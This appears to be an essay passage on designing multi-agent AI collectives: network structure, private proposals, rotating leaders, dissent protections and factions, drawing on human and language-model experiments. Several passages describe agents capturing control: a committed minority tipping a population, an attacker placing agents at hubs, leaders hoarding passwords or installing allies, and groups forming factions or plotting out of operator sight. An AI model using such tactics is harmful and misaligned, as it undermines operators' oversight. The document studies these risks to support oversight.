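Stubborn members can also preserve variety. When Zollman gave the scientists very strong initial opinions, the complete network became the best, because nobody abandoned a method too soon. But stubborn scientists in a ring often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Temporary diversity helped, lasting long enough for a group to test its options before giving way to agreement. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) likewise warns that mechanisms that preserve diversity can do harm when a community is slow to agree on a successful theory.

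Zollman uses stomach ulcers as a historical example. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, because the stain it used showed them poorly. Most researchers then abandoned the largely correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and did not return to it for about twenty years. One widely read result was enough to turn them away, even though no one had the power to forbid the research. The model is a weaker guide to the size of the benefit from slow communication, since the difference in performance between the networks depends on how much the two methods differ.

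### Groups that meet only sometimes

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested partial separation with people. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students worked in groups of six to find a remedy for a virtual virus, and each student had 72 attempts at combining three ingredients. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two paths. After the third step on a path, further progress required ingredients from both paths.

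In fully connected groups, each member saw everyone else's remedies after every attempt. The other groups were each split into three pairs. Members saw only their partner's remedies, but from the 36th attempt onwards individuals occasionally visited another pair.

| Discovery | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Third step on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Third step on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
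| Third step on both paths | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups scored higher early on but then stopped improving. Once they had made progress on one path, the first steps on the other scored lower, so nobody had a reason to take them. Every partly connected group that completed both paths then combined them.

Separating the pairs did not always produce variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same path. The percentages imply that there were twelve partly connected groups in total, so this happened in a quarter of them, as would be expected if each pair chose between the two paths at random. Assigning different paths to the pairs would have avoided this. Copies of one model may need such an assignment even more than people do, because they tend to make the same choice when left alone.

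The main contrary evidence comes from Mason and Watts, who reported 256 online experiments in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). Groups of 16 people searched a map for the most valuable point over 15 rounds. Each person saw the choices and scores of exactly three neighbours, so nobody was a hub, and the experiment tested the speed of communication separately from inequality in connections. The eight networks used differed in the average number of steps between people. Groups with shorter paths scored higher, even on maps with many peaks. Mason and Watts attributed this to people copying one another only partly and inexactly, which preserved enough variety for fast communication to help.

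*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalysed 232 of these games. The advantage of short paths is fairly clear if every game counts separately (*p* = 0.010) but less clear if each of the eight networks counts once (*p* = 0.082), and eight is a small number on which to base a general rule.

Derex and Boyd attribute the disagreement to the tasks. On Mason and Watts's map, a person stuck on a low peak could jump to any other point in the next round. In the search for a remedy, later discoveries required earlier ones, so a group that had neglected one line of discoveries could not skip to its end. Fast communication may therefore suit an AI collective tuning a program's settings, while partial separation may suit one developing several inventions that it might later combine.

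How well connected agents should be depends on how they learn from each other. A 2016 study described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* found that well-connected networks do better when members adopt the most common solution, and less connected ones do better when members copy the best performer. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) presents a model in which sparse networks do better if members mostly copy, and dense ones do better if members combine their perspectives to find new solutions.

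A group can also gather varied information without producing varied ideas. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, had people solve a problem in networks of 16. Members of tightly clustered networks gathered more diverse information but proposed less diverse theories. An operator whose agents consult many different documents could therefore wrongly conclude that the agents are considering many different explanations.

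### Tests with language-model agents

He and colleagues also ran Mason and Watts's task with groups of 16 agents on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, an agent's first choice was the exact centre of the map. The agents therefore began with almost no variety in their choices, and the shape of the network made no clear difference.

The researchers then added one sentence telling agents to choose their first point at random, and average scores rose by 9.4 points out of 100. With this instruction, shorter paths did help, but going from the longest to the shortest raised scores by only about 2.3 points. The instruction helped the group more than any choice among the eight networks, and it gave no agent power over another.

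Even on the hardest maps, the study found no sign of the advantage that Lazer and Friedman predicted for slower networks, even though the agents copied a neighbour's position 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 54% for people. The agents copied so much that most of them were in the same area after a few rounds, whatever the network. By the last round, agents were typically 2 to 3 squares apart and people about 10. The networks may have been too well connected to keep agents apart when they copied this often. The map also allowed jumps, so the experiment doesn't test Derex and Boyd's claim about combining separate lines of work.

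Chen and colleagues tested two ways of protecting independence when agents write research proposals. In the first, the nominal group technique developed for human meetings, each agent writes down its ideas before reading anyone else's. Agents that did this began with more varied ideas than agents in an ordinary discussion. In the second, software divided the agents into new random subgroups each round, and agents saw only what their own subgroup wrote. At the end, a leader read the discussion and wrote the proposal. Agents in the subgroups kept up more criticism in the later rounds than agents in an ordinary discussion.

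The leader in the subgroup design could not steer the discussion, since it joined only after the others had finished. But it still chose what went into the proposal. It read only the most recent rounds, so it might never see an idea that a subgroup dropped in the first round. Subgroups also seemed to reduce variety when the agents ran on o1-mini, and neither design fully overcame the tendency of GPT-5.1 agents to produce similar ideas. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents' assigned personas differed between some of these comparisons.

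The structure of a network also affects how easily a minority can take over. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated the naming game with choice probabilities measured from four language models. They placed committed agents in populations of 10,000 that had already settled on a word. On the network with the most unequal connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the word was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they held the least connected ones. An attacker that could choose its agents' positions would therefore need 300 agents, compared with 1,600 if the positions were random.

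For most of the models, populations on networks were also easier to tip than populations in which any agent could meet any other. Cutting connections can therefore slow agreement while making a collective easier to capture. This puts the aims of preserving variety and limiting power in direct conflict, although the experiment tested a choice between two words, not the production of ideas.

A fixed network may not be the best arrangement. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) describes programs that route information among agents according to what the agents currently know. In simulations, the best of them improved collective performance by 37% over the baselines. However, such a program controls the flow of information through the whole collective, so an agent that could edit it would have more power than any hub.

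### The chance that an unpopular idea survives

A simple calculation shows what separate groups can add. Suppose a group discards a good but unpopular idea with a probability of 0.7, so the idea survives with a probability of 0.3. If three groups consider it independently, the probability that at least one keeps it is:

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

If all three groups judge an idea identically, the chance that at least one keeps it is 0.3, the same as for a single group. If they judge identically half the time and independently the other half, the chance is about 0.48. Three groups of copies with the same prompts could therefore cost three times as much as one group and save hardly any more ideas.

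Adding more groups brings diminishing returns. With seven independent groups the probability is 0.92, but they need more than twice the resources of three. Bad ideas also survive more often when there are more groups. If each group has a 0.1 probability of letting through a given bad idea, the probability that at least one of three does so is 0.27.

An idea that survives in one group must still be chosen by the collective. Suppose the three groups send their ideas to a final judge that shares their taste and, like each group, discards the unpopular idea with a probability of 0.7. The collective then adopts the idea with a probability of 0.657 × 0.3, or about 0.20, compared with 0.3 for a single group free to act on its own decision. Separate groups help only if the judge uses better evidence than the groups did, for example by testing the idea instead of asking whether it sounds plausible.

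### Six designs compared

Operators can combine the following designs, though some combinations work badly. The entries are partly inferred, because few experiments have measured power and variety together.

| Design | Effect on power | Effect on variety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly separate groups | No agent reaches everyone directly | Groups can follow different paths | Groups may become factions |
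| Rotating leaders | No agent leads for long | Agendas can change from one leader to the next | Each leader may still dominate its own term |
| Private proposals before discussion | A leader cannot set everyone's starting point | More varied ideas at the start | Later discussion can undo the effect |
| Protected dissent | A majority cannot shut out a minority | Unpopular ideas stay available | A committed minority can exploit the protection |
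| Mixed models | Breaks up blocs of identical copies | Agents may make different mistakes | The strongest model may dominate |
| Free proposals, restricted authority to act | A persuasive agent cannot act alone | Agents can propose anything | Power shifts to whoever approves actions |

Private proposals involve the least conflict between limiting power and preserving variety of ideas. They require one extra step, create no lasting groups and stop an early speaker from influencing the rest. The agent that collects them could still withhold or rewrite a rival's proposal, but software that releases all the proposals at once, unedited, would prevent this.

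Rotating the leader role spreads power over time but not at any given moment. If the hub and two peers from the earlier example take turns as hub over three discussions, each has an average influence weight of 1/3, but the hub in each discussion still has a weight of 5/7. Rotation therefore helps more when a collective holds many discussions than when it has a single decision to make. If the leaders are copies with the same instructions, the discussions may still follow much the same agenda.

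Leaders must also hand over their powers with their title. If every leader learns the administrator's password and nobody changes it, then after ten leaders, ten agents can lock out the rest. A leader that picks its own successor can keep control through an ally, so choosing the successor by lottery is safer, at least if the agents are similarly capable. Each handover takes time and may lose information, so very short terms are wasteful. Agents in Chen and colleagues' subgroups were able to work with constantly changing partners, but the leader stayed the same.

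A collective could protect dissent by reserving a tenth of its computing budget for testing ideas that most agents reject, or by letting a minority attach a report that the leader cannot edit. Zollman's work on stubborn scientists suggests that such protection works best when information circulates freely. If dissenters are protected but isolated, the collective may never learn whether they were right.

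Protection for dissenters should let them propose and test ideas but not block other agents' work, since a few committed agents could otherwise stop everything. It should expire if the tests fail. To keep dissenters from looking more numerous than they are, software could show each argument once, however many agents or posts repeat it.

Mixing models makes agents' mistakes more likely to be independent, but it does not remove the effects of how the group is organised. When Chen and colleagues combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the types of group they compared still ranked the same way for variety. Factions could also form around the visible differences between models. If the main problem is that all the agents start in the same place, giving them different starting instructions is easier than mixing models, and He and colleagues did this with a single sentence.

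An operator can let agents propose ideas freely while strictly limiting what they can do. In a software project, any agent could write a correction and test it on a copy of the program, but only a separate process could change the version people use. Permission caps and separate roles would keep a persuasive agent from carrying out its plan alone. This design limits power and preserves a variety of ideas as long as agents can test ideas easily and safely.

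The conflict returns when testing an idea requires a scarce resource, such as a laboratory, or carries risks, such as harm to real customers. Whoever approves the tests then controls which ideas can be shown to work. Choosing some tests by lottery from the proposals that pass a safety check would weaken that power, but it would also fund more bad ideas.

### Keeping separate groups from hardening into factions

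Separate groups already have much of what a faction needs, including a private channel, a shared history and familiar partners. They lack a shared interest opposed to the rest of the collective, but an operator can easily create one by making the groups compete for computing time. Rewarding agents for the collective's result reduces this danger but also gives each group a reason to leave the hard work to the others.

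Agents should not vote in blocs by group either, because this can let a minority win. If three groups of three each cast one vote by internal majority, four agents, two in each of two groups, can outvote the other five. Groups that exist to produce ideas can send them to the whole collective, where each agent votes individually.

Reshuffling the groups makes lasting ties between agents less likely. If nine agents are split at random into three groups of three each round, any two have a 1 in 4 chance of sharing a group in a given round and a 1 in 256 chance of doing so four rounds in a row. But reshuffling also spreads ideas. If the three members of one group all go to different groups in the next round, they can carry an idea to all nine agents in two rounds. An operator that reshuffles too often therefore loses the variety of ideas that the groups were meant to protect.

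A compromise is to keep the groups apart until each has developed its own approach, then let the groups meet before dissolving them. Derex and Boyd's pairs worked alone for half of their attempts. Maximum separation is unlikely to be best, since small isolated groups can lose skills and miss useful discoveries. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) concluded that intermediate levels of fragmentation are best for accumulating innovations.

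Groups can also be private from one another without being hidden from their operator. A log that only the operator can read would keep one group's early ideas from influencing the others, while letting a person or a monitoring program look for plots. Agents that know about the log may avoid controversial ideas, so the operator should penalise harmful actions rather than strange proposals. The log also gives its reader considerable power, so a leading agent must not be able to access it.

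The amount of computing needed depends on whether the groups are new or come from dividing an existing collective. Three full-sized groups working on the same problem use about three times as many tokens as one. Dividing nine agents into three groups adds no agents, and it reduces the number of pairs that can exchange messages from 36 to 9. But the groups may repeat each other's work, and someone must compare their results at the end.

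Limiting which agents can interact can slow agreement. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, agents running on the model QwQ took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree when each had four neighbours as when any two agents could meet. With 16 neighbours each, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. A collective repairing a security flaw that attackers are already using should probably share everything immediately, because even a short delay may be too long.

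When there is more time, an operator has to avoid judging the groups too early. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups reached their best remedies after 35 attempts on average, just before the separate pairs began to meet. An operator that compared the designs at that point and gave all further resources to the leading design would have chosen groups that were about to stop improving.
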